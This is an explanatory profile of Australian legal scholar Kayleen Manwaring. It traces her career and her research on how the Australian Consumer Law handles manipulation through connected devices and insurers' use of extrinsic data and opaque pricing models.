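# Kayleen Manwaring: from technology lawyer to consumer law scholar at UNSW

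## How did Kayleen Manwaring move from legal practice to UNSW?

Kayleen Manwaring is an Australian legal scholar who studies how well contract and consumer law apply to new technology. She is an associate professor in the School of Private and Commercial Law at UNSW Law & Justice, the law faculty of the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Before becoming an academic, she worked for many years as a commercial lawyer in Sydney and London, mostly on technology contracts. In her 2019 doctoral thesis, she examined what happens to Australian consumers when they contract for connected devices.

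Much of her research examines how the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) applies to one type of product. The ACL, the national consumer protection law, took effect in 2011. It forbids businesses to mislead customers or treat them unconscionably (roughly, to exploit them in a way that offends good conscience), voids unfair terms in standard-form contracts, and guarantees buyers goods of acceptable quality. A shopper whose new fridge breaks down after three months can use it to demand a remedy from the shop.

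The products are part of the Internet of Things, a term for everyday objects, such as fridges, cars and fitness trackers, that contain computers and exchange data over networks. Someone who buys a connected fridge gets an appliance, software, a remote service and usually several sets of terms to accept. The manufacturer can keep collecting data and changing the software for years after the sale.

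### Degrees and legal practice

Manwaring holds degrees in arts and law from the University of Sydney, the law degree with first-class honours. She also has two graduate diplomas from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), one in communications and one in legal practice, the practical training that prepares law graduates for admission as solicitors. UNSW awarded her a Master of Laws in media, communications and information technology, and later her doctorate. Her staff profile, UNSW's *Associate Professor Kayleen Manwaring*, gives a year only for the doctoral thesis. It also lists two undated places on a Dean's List for the best performance in a subject, one for E-commerce Law and one for Law & the Culture Industries, so she was already interested in technology and media as a student.

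Her first professional job was as an information consultant at Andersen Consulting, now Accenture. UNSW's profile lists her legal employers as Blake Dawson (now Ashurst) and Freehills (now Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer), both large Australian commercial firms; AMP, an Australian financial services company; and SJ Berwin, a London firm that later became part of King & Wood Mallesons. The profile gives no dates for these jobs and does not show which roles she held at which employer. According to *Kayleen Manwaring*, an author page on the business school's news site, UNSW BusinessThink, she is a solicitor of the Supreme Court of New South Wales and of the Federal and High Courts of Australia, and was formerly a solicitor in England and Wales.

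She worked in three capacities, including commercial lawyer and in-house counsel. As a commercial lawyer, she advised on business deals and contracts. As in-house counsel, she was employed by the organisation she advised, presumably AMP, the only employer on the list that is not a law firm. In-house lawyers tend to work with a contract throughout its life, including when something goes wrong.

The third capacity was knowledge management, in which lawyers at large firms keep the firm's legal knowledge in usable form. They draft and update the model contracts that colleagues adapt for each client, circulate notes on new cases and statutes, look after research collections and train junior staff. This is probably the job in a commercial firm closest to academic work, since it involves reading the law closely and explaining it to others. An older profile from the International Association of Privacy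 Professionals (IAPP), *Kayleen Manwaring*, lists "law firm management" instead, which would mean running the business side of a firm. UNSW's wording is more likely to be right because it is more specific and appears in several of the university's profiles.

As a practising lawyer, she worked mainly on the acquisition and licensing of technology, along with intellectual property and communications. If an insurer orders a new computer system for handling claims, for example, its lawyer has to settle what the supplier will deliver and when, how the insurer will test the system before paying, how fast the supplier must fix faults, who will own any code the project produces, and how much the supplier must pay if the system fails or leaks data. Suppliers seldom sell software outright. Instead, the supplier keeps the copyright and grants the customer a licence, which sets how many people may use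 the program, on which machines and for how long, and whether the customer may copy it, alter it or pass it on.

Manwaring's legal practice was in contracts between companies, whose lawyers can bargain over every one of these points. Her scholarship is largely about consumer contracts, such as the one a person accepts when installing a smart doorbell at home. Those contracts cover many of the same points, but the supplier will not negotiate the terms.

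### Early writing

Her earliest publication, a 1992 note on the case *Autodesk v Dyason*, predates her academic career. It appeared in the *Sydney Law Review*, the journal of the law school where she took her first law degree. Her profiles do not date that degree, so it is unclear whether she wrote the note as a student.

The case was an early test of copyright in software. Autodesk sold its drafting program AutoCAD with a small hardware lock that plugged into the computer. The program sent signals to the lock as it ran, and stopped working unless the replies matched a table in its own code. A rival worked out the correct replies by measuring the lock's output, and built a substitute lock that gave them. In 1992 the High Court of Australia held that the substitute infringed Autodesk's copyright, even though its designer had worked only from the lock, because the sequence of replies inside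 it reproduced a substantial part of the program. Autodesk could therefore use copyright in a few lines of data to stop a rival from making compatible hardware. This was a useful issue for a future technology lawyer to have thought about, and it has come back with devices whose software hinders repair.

She published little for some years afterwards. UNSW lists a four-page piece on digital terrestrial television, written with N. Abrahams, in 1997, and a one-page review of a book on unjust enrichment in 1998. An article followed in 2005 on the copyright effects of chapter 17 of the Australia–US Free Trade Agreement, the chapter that committed Australia to longer copyright terms. That makes four items in fourteen years, which is normal for a practising lawyer who also writes.

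Between 2009 and 2012, Manwaring published five articles in legal journals, all on online or mobile services. One of the two from 2009, "Canning the spam five years on", compared how Australia and the United States regulate spam. The two countries had passed their laws within months of each other in 2003. Australia's Spam Act requires a business to have the recipient's consent before it sends a commercial message, while the American CAN-SPAM Act lets a business send messages until the recipient opts out. Five years of experience under both laws allowed a fair comparison of the two approaches.

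The other 2009 article, "Data breach notifications: an Australian perspective", dealt with an organisation's duty to tell people when it has exposed their personal information. Many American states had imposed this duty by then, but Australia had no general duty in force until 2018.

In 2010 she turned to network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour or slow particular services. Her article on the issues for Australia appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review*, an international journal that later published two of her better-known co-written papers, on connected objects in 2015 and on insurance in 2022.

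The 2011 article is the closest to her later work. It examined whether Australian courts would enforce "clickwrap" and "browsewrap" terms, and drew on lessons from the United States and the United Kingdom. With clickwrap, the user must click a button marked "I agree" or similar before continuing. With browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link on the page, and the business argues that anyone who uses the site has accepted them. Under a long-standing rule of contract law, a person can be bound by terms she has never read, provided she had reasonable notice of them and did something that counts as agreement. Clicking a button is fairly good evidence of agreement, but merely using a website is much weaker evidence, particularly where the link is hard to find. The problem is worse with connected devices, which may have no screen on which to show the terms.

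The last of the five, in 2012, concerned a dispute between the National Rugby League and the telephone company Optus. Optus ran a service that recorded free-to-air broadcasts at a customer's request and played them back on the customer's phone, sometimes within minutes. Copyright law allowed people to record a programme at home to watch later. The Full Federal Court held that Optus made the recordings, at least jointly with the customer, and so could not rely on that exception. Manwaring presented the paper to the Australasian Law Teachers Association in July 2012, which suggests that she was teaching by then or about to start.

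Her profiles do not list where she worked when she wrote these pieces, so they do not establish when she left practice. Her subjects gradually changed from software copyright and broadcasting, which chiefly interest companies and their advisers, to spam, data breaches and click-through terms, which concern what businesses do to ordinary users.

### From the business school to the law faculty

Manwaring began teaching at UNSW in the business school. According to UNSW Allens Hub, the university's research centre for technology, law and innovation, she taught corporations law and intellectual property to business students for several years. None of her profiles gives the year she started. Her earliest publication connected with this teaching is an October 2014 poster, written with M. Connor, on using the online learning platform Moodle to tailor teaching for business law students.

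Manwaring worked in the School of Taxation and Business Law, whose students were mostly heading for accounting and management and needed enough law to recognise a legal problem and know when to ask for help. She took this teaching seriously. She published on online feedback with a colleague, F. Martin, gave a joint talk in 2019 on "taking law beyond the lawyers", and in 2020 co-wrote a text on the economic and legal principles of business decisions. The school also influenced her research. She wrote with Pamela Hanrahan about whether company directors are personally liable for cyber security failures, and with D. Boccabella about how profits taken out of companies are taxed. The school gave her its research achievement award in 2018.

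She was working on her doctorate in the same years. IAPP's profile describes her as a senior lecturer who was still finalising her thesis. Academics in most fields need a doctorate to get their first post, but law schools have long hired experienced practitioners without one, and Manwaring seems to have been hired this way. UNSW BusinessThink lists her in her present school with a PhD "in progress". She joined that school in 2021, two years after the date of the thesis, so someone must have updated her school on the page but not the status of her PhD.

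In 2021, Manwaring transferred within UNSW from the business faculty to Law & Justice. There she has taught two core subjects, Contracts and Business Associations, and three specialist ones: online content regulation, comparative law and technology, and the law and policy of cyber security. The ARC Postgraduate Council, a student body, named her course coordinator of the year in 2021.

Manwaring was promoted to associate professor between June 2022 and May 2024, but the exact date is not published. She was a senior lecturer on 20 June 2022, according to the author note of an article she wrote that month with two colleagues. By May 2024, the web address of her UNSW Allens Hub profile included the title of associate professor, although the text still used "Dr".

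For part of that period, in 2022–2023, she was a senior research fellow at the Allens Hub. She had already begun to build a research stream there called "Challenges for a Cyber-Physical World". Cyber-physical systems use computers to sense or control physical things, as in a car or a pacemaker. UNSW lists four small grants from the hub for the stream, the first in 2021, worth about $39,000 in total. The same list includes a Law & Justice research fellowship for 2022 that she did not take up. No reason is given, though the two fellowships would have overlapped. She remained a member of the hub after her fellowship there ended, and was still leading the stream in May 2024.

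Manwaring was Director of Undergraduate Studies for the law programme in May 2024 and still held the post in April 2026. She has also sat on UNSW's Academic Board. She belongs to the university's Institute for Cyber Security and its AI Institute, and to the research committee of the Consumer Policy Research Centre, an Australian think tank.

After the hub fellowship, Manwaring held two visiting posts abroad. In 2024 she was a visiting scholar at the Yong Pung How School of Law at Singapore Management University, where she gave a seminar in October comparing how countries regulate the security of consumer devices. In 2025 she was a short-term visiting fellow at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where she gave a seminar in November on the governance of quantum technologies, a newer interest. She has also taught as a visitor in Hong Kong, and at King's College London and the University of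 Zurich.

### Is she a member of ADM+S?

It is less clear whether Manwaring has ever belonged to the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a research network based at RMIT University in Melbourne. UNSW is one of its nine Australian universities, according to UNSW's *Automated Decision-Making and Society*. The centre's website carries an article under her name, and she has written repeatedly with its members, but this does not establish that she was a member herself.

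However, ADM+S has formal rules for membership, and its *Membership Policy* (2025) sets out nine categories of individual member. Even an affiliate, who has no obligation to do research for the centre and receives no funding from it, needs a nomination from a chief or partner investigator, a recommendation from the leader of a university node and approval from the executive committee. Writing a paper with a member is therefore not enough to become an affiliate.

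The centre's lists for 2023, 2025 and 2026 do not confirm that she went through this process. ADM+S's *Annual Report 2023* names all 268 members of that year, from chief investigators to students, and she is not among them. She is also missing from the October 2025 version of ADM+S's *Affiliates* page and the June 2026 version of its *Associate Investigators* page. Her UNSW profile of April 2026 has a long paragraph of fellowships and memberships that does not mention the centre.

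The author note on the article on the centre's website supports the same conclusion. ADM+S republished the article, *Insurance firms can skim your online data to price your insurance* (Bednarz, Manwaring and Weatherall, 2022), from the news site The Conversation. The note lists Manwaring at the Allens Hub and the law school, and her co-authors Zofia Bednarz and Kimberlee Weatherall at the University of Sydney. Bednarz and Weatherall did have ties to the centre. *Insurance Underwriting in an Open Data Era* (Bednarz, Dolman and Weatherall, 2022), a conference paper from the month before, gives ADM+S as an affiliation for both, and the 2023 report lists Bednarz as an associate investigator and Weatherall as a chief investigator.

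The collaboration didn't need ADM+S to get started either. Bednarz worked at UNSW from 2020 to 2022, and in 2020 she and Manwaring won a $5,000 grant from UNSW's Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation for a project on AI, big data and financial services. The same centre partly funded their insurance research, according to the funding declaration in the University of Sydney's *Is your insurance company watching you online* (2022).

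Manwaring has looser connections to ADM+S through other organisations and people. The UNSW AI Institute, of which she is a member, lists ADM+S in its *Affiliate groups*. The Consumer Policy Research Centre, on whose research committee she sits, is an ADM+S partner organisation. Jackie Leach Scully, a chief investigator at the ADM+S node at UNSW, was among her co-authors on a 2024 report on repairing medical devices.

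The lists don't rule out a brief affiliation in another year. ADM+S's *Annual Reports* run from 2020 to 2025, and Manwaring could have joined and left before 2023 or within 2024. Without a document that names her as a member, it is safer to say that she has collaborated with ADM+S researchers while working at UNSW.

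## What did her doctoral research argue about connected devices and consumer manipulation?

In her 2019 doctoral thesis, *Surfing the third wave of computing: consumer contracting with eObjects in Australia*, Manwaring argued that connected devices would give firms far more opportunity to exploit the biases and weaknesses of individual customers. She then examined how well the Australian Consumer Law dealt with such conduct and found gaps. The thesis was under embargo until July 2021, but by then she had published much of the argument in articles.

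The project began as a study of contract law. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Computing*, a paper for a doctoral consortium in Rome in April 2016, Manwaring asked how people agree to terms on a device that has no screen, and whether a wave, a blink or a step into a room could count as a click on "I agree". She compared two ways of buying the same dress from Myer, an Australian department store. A customer in the shop only had to pay the price on the tag, while an online customer also accepted more than 3,500 words of terms, including one that let outside advertisers track which pages she visited next. Manwaring doubted that anyone would read those terms through internet-connected glasses.

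According to UNSW, that project won the consortium's prize for best PhD project, and in April 2018 she won the Google Prize for best postgraduate paper at the Aberdeen conference of BILETA, the British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association. Her finished thesis still had "contracting" in its title, but the problem it examined in depth was manipulation, which raises the same question of how much weight to give a consumer's agreement.

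### Why she needed a new word

Manwaring had to define which connected devices she meant before she could ask how the law treats them. In *Surfing the third wave of computing* (2015), she and Roger Clarke, a Canberra consultant and academic who works on information technology, reviewed two decades of technical writing. They found four main names for roughly the same development, which they called the "third wave". In the first wave many people shared one mainframe, in the second each person had a computer, and in the third many people deal with many machines, most of which don't look like computers.

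The names came from rival organisations. Mark Weiser of Xerox's research laboratory coined "ubiquitous computing" in the early 1990s for tiny computers spread through the physical world. IBM promoted a similar idea as "pervasive computing". "Ambient intelligence" came from workshops that Philips commissioned in 1998, and it lasted in Europe largely because the European Union funded research on it. In the same year Kevin Ashton pitched an "Internet of Things" to Procter & Gamble, meaning everyday goods fitted with radio tags and sensors. Some researchers carefully distinguished these terms, while others used them as synonyms. Manwaring and Clarke noticed that the choice of term often depended on who was funding the work.

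Another problem with the term "Internet of Things" was that many of the standard examples don't use the internet. A smart door lock may communicate only with its owner's phone over Bluetooth, so a lawyer who took the term literally would exclude it.

Their replacement was the "eObject", short for enhanced object. It is a physical thing that is not inherently a computer but has at least one built-in processor that can collect and handle data and communicate. An eObject must have all of these features, but it doesn't need an internet connection or the ability to move anything. It can be a living thing, such as an animal with a chip under its skin. The definition is slightly imprecise, because the paper counts smartphones as eObjects and it is hard to see how a smartphone is not inherently a computer.

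The definition was one of three parts of the framework. Manwaring and Clarke also classified how eObjects interact with people, other devices and their surroundings, because an interaction can create a legal relationship. For example, there may be a contract when a transmitter in a shop contacts a passing phone and takes a payment. The third part was a list of 17 attributes that eObjects often have but need not have, such as mobility, dependence on a remote service, weak security and a traceable location. A smart fridge may contain several eObjects at once: shelves that track food, a screen that orders more, and a door that counts how often it opens. Someone studying the fridge's effect on privacy would look at different attributes from someone studying who pays when it fails.

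The word has not replaced competing terms, and even Manwaring and Clarke used "Internet of Things" in the title of a 2021 article on televisions. The checklist was more useful, and Manwaring built the next two stages of her thesis on it.

### Testing the old rules first

In *Kickstarting Reconnection*, a 2017 article in the *Deakin Law Review*, Manwaring set out a method to help lawyers resist the temptation to call for new law in response to new technology. The method starts from sociotechnical change, meaning the new things, activities and relationships that a technology makes possible. Such a change may or may not cause what the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls regulatory disconnection, a gap between the law and what people can now do, so the researcher has to check.

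Her example was a stolen driverless car. Stealing one is the same offence under the New South Wales Crimes Act as stealing any other car. But if the thief then crashes, it is much less clear who pays. It might be the thief, the owner, the manufacturer or the outside developer whose faulty software let the thief in.

She classified the gaps using four categories from Lyria Bennett Moses, also at UNSW. A new activity may cause harm that no rule addresses. It may be uncertain how an existing rule applies. A rule may cover too much or too little. Or a rule may be obsolete because people no longer do what it regulates, its justification has gone, or it has become too hard to enforce. These problems call for different remedies. A clear judgment may be enough to resolve uncertainty about a rule, as with the 2006 Federal Court decision that a click on a website button could amount to a signed contract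 in writing. Creating a missing rule usually requires legislation, such as the right to sue for wrongful death that New South Wales introduced in 1846, after the arrival of the railways.

Manwaring accepted that premature regulation can drive away useful investment, but she was more worried about delay. She relied on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that regulators at first know too little about a technology to control it well, and that by the time they know enough, the companies that profit from it are strong enough to resist. She therefore favoured looking for problems before they became common, which meant that some of her argument had to rest on forecasts.

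Manwaring applied the method to consumer law in "Emerging information technologies: challenges for consumers", a 2017 article in the *Oxford University Commonwealth Law Journal*. She examined the attributes of eObjects for outcomes that conflict with the goals of Australian consumer law, which include well-informed consumers, safe products, fair practices, protection for vulnerable people and accessible remedies. A device that was merely new or annoying did not meet this test. One of the challenges was lock-in, where a customer cannot easily leave a supplier. In a 2019 paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), she and Cachelin Hall identified others, including exposure of private information, unwanted surveillance by companies and the state, and physical injury. She pursued manipulation further than any other challenge.

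### What counts as digital consumer manipulation

Manwaring defines digital consumer manipulation as a firm's use of personal data gathered through digital technology, combined with research on how people make decisions, to exploit a consumer's biases, emotions or vulnerabilities for profit. The idea comes from the American scholar Calo (2014), who argued that companies could now find, and even trigger, weaknesses in particular individuals instead of relying on the ones most people share. He called this "digital market manipulation". Manwaring changed "market" to "consumer" because Australian corporations law already has an offence of market manipulation, which concerns the pricing of financial products, and because she was interested in harm to individuals, whether or not it affected a whole market.

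The most detailed public version of her legal argument is a 9,906-word paper on the University of Aberdeen's website, *Protecting consumers against manipulation in the context of emerging technologies*. It has no byline, but it is very probably her BILETA prize entry. It opens with almost the same sentence as her thesis abstract and relies on her articles throughout, and the conference met in Aberdeen. She also published a 41-page article on the subject in the *Competition and Consumer Law Journal* in 2018.

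Advertisers have always tried to persuade people, but Manwaring argued that connected devices give them better data and better ways to deliver advertisements. Often only one or two people use a hairbrush or fitness band, so its records describe a person rather than a household. It may also record where that person is, and when. The same device, or another one nearby, can then carry the advertisement. By 2017 some Australian shops had beacons, small transmitters that detect a customer's phone and send it an offer. If such a system had access to a marketing profile showing that a man likes shoes, it could send him a voucher for the pair in the next aisle, whereas a shop assistant meeting him for the first time wouldn't know his tastes.

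Manwaring had some evidence of how much firms were actually doing this. She cited a 2015 study that found computers could judge personality from online behaviour more accurately than people could, and a 2017 study that found consumers bought more when advertisements matched their psychological traits. But both used data from Facebook, not from household devices. Beacons were not yet widespread, and she reported that shops had used them with "varying levels of success".

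She acknowledged that she was covering practices that were "merely possible" as well as known ones, and that corporate secrecy kept outsiders from learning much about the rest. The point about secrecy is fair, but secrecy also makes her forecast hard to disprove, since a lack of evidence could mean that a practice is well hidden or that it doesn't exist. Her account of firms' behaviour is best treated as a plausible prediction. Her legal analysis rests on statutes and judgments that anyone can check, and holds however common the practices turn out to be.

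### Jessica and the ACL

To test the law, she invented two residents of a new block of smart flats. One, Jessica, runs her own business. On Monday morning she looks in the bathroom mirror and complains aloud about her wrinkles, within range of Max, her voice assistant. Her connected hairbrush glows red because she is brushing too hard. That evening she watches some videos on marketing and notices an advertisement for a beauty product. The next day, on Max's recommendation, she takes her daughter to the local shopping centre. A billboard at the entrance shows a tired, newly unemployed woman who uses a beauty product and becomes the glamorous head of her own consulting firm. As Jessica leaves, an offer appears on her phone for wrinkle cream at $150 instead of $200, and she buys it.

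At 9:30 that night, while packing for a work trip, Jessica asks Max to order flowers for her sister's birthday the next day. The price is about twice what she paid for the same flowers two weeks before. She is too busy to look elsewhere, and her sister has been having a hard time, so she pays. In Manwaring's account, the company behind Max knew about the birthday, the sister's recent calls and what Jessica had been willing to pay before. It raised the price because she was in a hurry, and may have shared the extra money with the florist.

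The ACL bans particular sales techniques, including bait advertising, pyramid schemes and certain pricing practices. A firm could use Max to carry out one of these, but the bans don't cover manipulation in general or what happened to Jessica.

**Section 29** applies only if the seller makes a false or misleading representation on one of a list of subjects, including price. Max quoted a price for the flowers and charged it. Sellers may charge different customers different amounts, as car dealers do. When the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, issued guidance in 2016 on demand-based pricing such as Uber's, it objected only to untrue statements about the prices. If Max had described the flowers as commission-free, Jessica would have a case.

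She might find it easier to challenge another purchase in the story. When she asks for cheaper insurance, Max replies that her present policy suits her needs best. If the company had programmed that answer to earn a commission, it would look like an ordinary misleading statement, and the equivalent provisions for financial services could well apply.

**The ban on misleading or deceptive conduct (section 18)** is broader, because the High Court has held that a seller can breach it without making a misrepresentation. The conduct must still lead someone into error, or be likely to, and Manwaring's main legal argument is about which errors count. She drew on the American scholar Richard Craswell, who in 1985 distinguished false beliefs about facts from other effects of advertising, such as changes in what people value or how they decide. She called mistakes of the second kind "normative errors".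 If the billboard convinces Jessica that she must hide her wrinkles to succeed in business, she has made a normative error, even though she believes nothing false about the cream.

Manwaring then looked at the cases in which Australian courts had found misleading conduct without a plain misrepresentation. They involved silence, opinions, predictions, statements of law and the unauthorised use of fictional characters. In each type of case, consumers had been wrong about a fact. When a company used a character without permission, for instance, consumers wrongly believed the owner had agreed. She concluded that section 18 does not reach normative errors.

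This is convincing for the wrinkle cream but less so for the flowers. A person who asks her own assistant to order something might reasonably expect to be told that its provider has raised the price and is taking a share. If a court agreed, the company's silence would have led her into a factual error after all. Manwaring thought a breach unlikely because consumers have no general expectation of equal prices, but a hidden share of the mark-up is a separate issue.

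Section 18 is also limited because courts ask how ordinary or reasonable members of the audience would respond. Judges in the 1970s were fairly generous, and included people of "somewhat less than average intelligence" while leaving out the "quite unusually stupid". In 1982 Chief Justice Gibbs held that the section is not meant to protect people who fail to take reasonable care of their own interests. Manwaring objects that manipulation works by weakening that care. Her other character, Salil, is a nurse with type 1 diabetes and a tight budget. His phone offers him his favourite donuts as he walks past the shop, tired, at about the time he gave in to a similar offer the week before. The donuts really are on special, and a reasonable person could walk on, but the firm has picked the moment when Salil is least likely to do so.

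A consumer who sues for damages can ask the court to consider what each side knew about the other, so the firm's profile of Jessica would be relevant. But the court would still measure her reaction against that of a reasonable person in her position.

The provisions on **unconscionable conduct (sections 21 and 22)** look more promising. A court may consider whether the firm used unfair tactics, how its prices compare with others', whether it treated customers consistently, what it failed to disclose and whether it acted in good faith. Most of these factors are relevant to the flowers. The court can also examine a system of conduct without identifying a particular victim, which makes the provisions suitable for cases about pricing algorithms.

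The result is hard to predict. Manwaring could find no precise meaning of "unconscionable" in the statute or the cases. Judges disagreed over whether it required a high level of "moral obloquy", meaning serious moral blame, or only a breach of accepted community standards, and some had deliberately left the question open to keep the law flexible. Jessica might win, but her lawyer could not confidently tell her that she would, and a firm designing a product like Max could not learn from the cases which conduct is unconscionable.

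### Are broad rules enough?

A defender of the present law would reply that such provisions are meant to be flexible. Parliament cannot list every trick in advance, so it writes a general standard and leaves courts to apply it. Some lawyers think the standard already covers manipulative design. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, platforms risk unconscionable conduct claims if they use design or algorithms to exploit consumers' dependency or make leaving unreasonably difficult.

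Other parts of the ACL may also help. In *Please Watch this Ad ... Or Else*, Giancaspro (2023) argued that section 50, which bans coercion, could cover advertisements that stop playing when the viewer looks away. But he also wanted Parliament to define coercion more clearly, and his argument depends on compulsion, whereas nobody forced Jessica or Salil to do anything.

UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry* (2022), which draws heavily on Manwaring's thesis, sets out her argument that courts develop a general standard one case at a time, so businesses and consumers lack guidance while the technology keeps changing. Judges who stretch an old doctrine to fit every new practice may also make it unmanageable. Many cases will never begin, because a consumer who doesn't know that a firm manipulated her will feel only buyer's remorse and blame herself.

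The last point is the hardest to answer because it would apply however broadly Parliament wrote the rule, so a general ban on unfair conduct, which many advocates wanted, would not be enough by itself. The objection still has some force, since a regulator could bring a strong test case on unconscionable conduct and settle part of the uncertainty. But the view that the ACL has gaps has spread beyond academia. Stakeholders told the Australian Treasury (2025) that manipulative practices were falling through them, and JD Supra's *Australia's Digital Economy On Notice* (2026) describes a federal bill that would ban some unfair trading practices from July 2027 if passed.

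She was sceptical of requiring firms to tell consumers what they are doing, because most people ignore disclosures and some tactics may work even on people who understand them. A narrow ban has more appeal. The ACL already has special rules for door-to-door selling, because an unexpected salesperson on the doorstep puts people in a weak position whether or not they agree to buy. But narrow rules quickly become outdated. The submission gives the example of the DETOUR Bill, an American proposal against manipulative user interfaces, which might cover a website menu but miss a device that times its offers according to the customer's blood sugar.

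The submission combines several measures in a structure it credits to her thesis. A general prohibition would come with a blacklist of specific unfair practices, as in European Union law. Regulators could halt a doubtful practice while they reviewed it, and could add to the blacklist without waiting for Parliament. Funded panels would assess new technology. Firms would have to disclose their data use, the inferences they draw about customers and the results of their behavioural research, in confidence, to a regulator able to understand the information. In Jessica's case, the ACCC or a similar agency could find out why the flowers had doubled in price without waiting for her to suspect anything.

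## What has she found about AI, data and consumers since the doctorate?

Since her doctorate, Manwaring has focused her AI research on insurance, working mostly with Zofia Bednarz. They found that Australian law does little to stop insurers from pricing policies with data that customers never gave them. Anti-discrimination law is the main exception, but customers may never find out that they have a case under it.

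Insurers openly charge different people different prices, whereas a florist who charges Jessica double because she is in a hurry would prefer that she didn't know. Most customers accept insurers' pricing because some people are more likely to claim than others. The legal argument is therefore about which facts an insurer may use and what it must tell the customer. Insurance also has its own statute, the Insurance Contracts Act 1984, which imposes duties that a florist doesn't have.

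### How the data reaches an insurer

Insurers traditionally learned about customers by asking them questions. Bednarz and colleagues noted in their paper for actuaries that these questions had to be easy to understand and answer, and few enough that people didn't give up. A car insurer could ask about past accidents, but not about five years of grocery shopping.

Extrinsic data is anything an insurer learns about a customer from another source. In their June 2022 article for The Conversation, Bednarz, Manwaring and Kimberlee Weatherall described three such sources. The first was loyalty schemes. Grocery history can reveal a person's diet, household size, health conditions and addictions. According to SmartCompany, the Coles and Qantas schemes also collect information such as locations, browsing history and inflight entertainment use. Qantas and the supermarket chain Woolworths also sell insurance.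 Bednarz and Manwaring (2021) reported in *Keeping the (Good) Faith* that both offered discounts linked to the data in their rewards schemes.

The second source was social media, where a person's posts, pictures, likes and groups together describe them fairly precisely. The third was banking records. Under the Consumer Data Right, a federal scheme, a bank must send a customer's records to another accredited business if the customer asks. The government presented this as a way to help people find better deals, but an accredited insurer could refuse to cover anyone who didn't share their records.

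The insurer can then feed all this into a machine-learning model, which finds patterns linking past customers' records to their claims. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. When a new customer applies, the model uses these patterns to predict how much she will cost the insurer.

Sometimes nobody can tell what the patterns mean. In 2017 researchers at the American department store Sears designed a model that turned each customer's shopping history into a list of perhaps 200 numbers, to help recommend products. No single number stood for anything recognisable, such as age or income. Bednarz and Manwaring pointed out that a data broker could sell profiles like these to an insurer. The numbers might encode a customer's race or religion, and neither the customer nor the insurer would be able to tell.

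### Pricing drivers by their phones

Jerry, an American insurance broker, analysed the driving of some 20,000 people and concluded that Android users were safer drivers than iPhone users. In their 2022 article, Bednarz, Manwaring and Weatherall asked what was stopping insurers from using such results to set premiums.

Jerry's comparison shows a difference between two groups, and an insurer could profit from that difference without being able to explain it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in every 100 Android users and 6 in every 100 iPhone users make a claim each year, and that the claims cost the same on average. An insurer that charged iPhone users a fifth more would match its premiums to its costs better than a rival that ignored which phone a customer used, but 94 of every 100 iPhone users would pay the extra and make no claim that year.

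The comparison doesn't show that phones affect driving. iPhone and Android users may differ in age, income or where they live, and an insurer that already knew those things might learn nothing more from the phone. A driver who switched to Android for a cheaper premium would be just as likely to crash as before. The comparison also isn't evidence that any insurer has priced policies this way.

Insurers have always relied on group averages, so young drivers pay more even though most of them don't crash. But young drivers generally know that their age affects the price, while few people would guess that their phone affects it too.

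### The case for finer pricing

Insurers have a good argument for using more data. If premiums match risk more closely, careful people no longer subsidise careless ones. Bednarz and Manwaring accepted that many customers might pay less, and that linking prices to behaviour could encourage people to take more care.

They replied that other customers would pay more, or find no insurer willing to cover them, because of risks they could not change. In the 2022 article they added that insurers are meant to pool risk and compensate the unlucky. They also worried that low-risk people who cannot or will not share their data could be unable to prove they are low-risk, and end up paying more than they did before the Consumer Data Right existed.

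They used genetic testing as a precedent. Researchers had found that some life insurers counted a customer's genetic condition against her but ignored treatment that had lowered the risk. Some people avoided tests and medical studies because they feared losing access to life insurance. From July 2019 an industry moratorium restricted insurers' use of adverse test results.

Their reply is strongest when the customer cannot change the fact in question or doesn't know that it counts. It is weaker when a device records how hard a driver brakes, if she chose to install it and could just as easily have refused.

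### Anti-discrimination law

Australian insurers can mostly choose their own pricing factors, which can generally include a customer's phone. The main limits concern protected attributes, which under federal law include age, disability, sex and race.

Even here, insurers have exemptions. An insurer may charge more because of age, disability or sex if it reasonably relies on actuarial or statistical data and the discrimination is reasonable in all the circumstances. If no such data exists and the insurer can't reasonably get any, it may use other relevant factors to justify discrimination based on age or disability, but not sex.

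Bednarz and Manwaring argued that an insurer using an opaque model would have trouble meeting this test. In *Ingram v QBE*, a Victorian tribunal decided in 2015 that an insurer must have known about the data and applied it when it made the decision, so evidence it finds later doesn't count. An insurer with an opaque model may be able to show that the model predicts claims well, but not which facts about a customer raised her premium. It can't easily rely on "other relevant factors" either, because it would first have to show that no relevant data was available.

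Removing the protected attribute from the data doesn't solve the problem. If sex helps to predict an outcome, a model can use clothes purchases or Netflix choices as proxies for sex. The insurer will also find it harder to check for bias without a record of each customer's sex.

It can also be difficult to decide whether a model discriminates. Suppose people with depression pay more on average for car insurance. If the model is responding to accident history, a person with depression and a clean record pays the same as anyone else with a clean record. If it charges her more regardless of her record, it is discriminating, and the insurer has to show that this is reasonable.

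So the law constrains insurers, but a customer has to suspect discrimination before she can use it. When Apple launched a credit card in the United States in 2019, some married couples compared their credit limits and alleged that the card favoured men. New York's financial regulator investigated and found in 2021 that the differences came from the applicants' credit histories and finances. The couples had no way of knowing this, and a woman who applied alone would have had nobody's limit to compare with her own.

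Insurers have also broken much simpler rules. Victoria's equal opportunity commission found that three travel insurers had issued more than 365,000 policies that unlawfully discriminated against people with mental health conditions.

### Disclosure and good faith

For centuries insurance law assumed that customers knew more about their risks than insurers did. Lord Mansfield explained in *Carter v Boehm* in 1766 that the customer alone knew most of the important facts, so the insurer had to trust her. Customers therefore had to disclose anything relevant, even if the insurer hadn't asked about it. Bednarz and Manwaring argued that extrinsic data undermines this reasoning, because an insurer can now learn about a customer's risk without asking her.

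Australia relaxed the duty for consumers on 5 October 2021. They now only have to take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything, which leaves insurers to ask the right questions. The change followed a royal commission into banks and insurers. The commission hadn't considered AI, but it had examined how the life insurer TAL treated a customer who was diagnosed with cancer soon after buying income protection insurance. TAL then sought an opinion on whether it would have refused the policy if it had known about certain earlier symptoms. Years of shopping and browsing records would make it much easier for insurers to look for such excuses.

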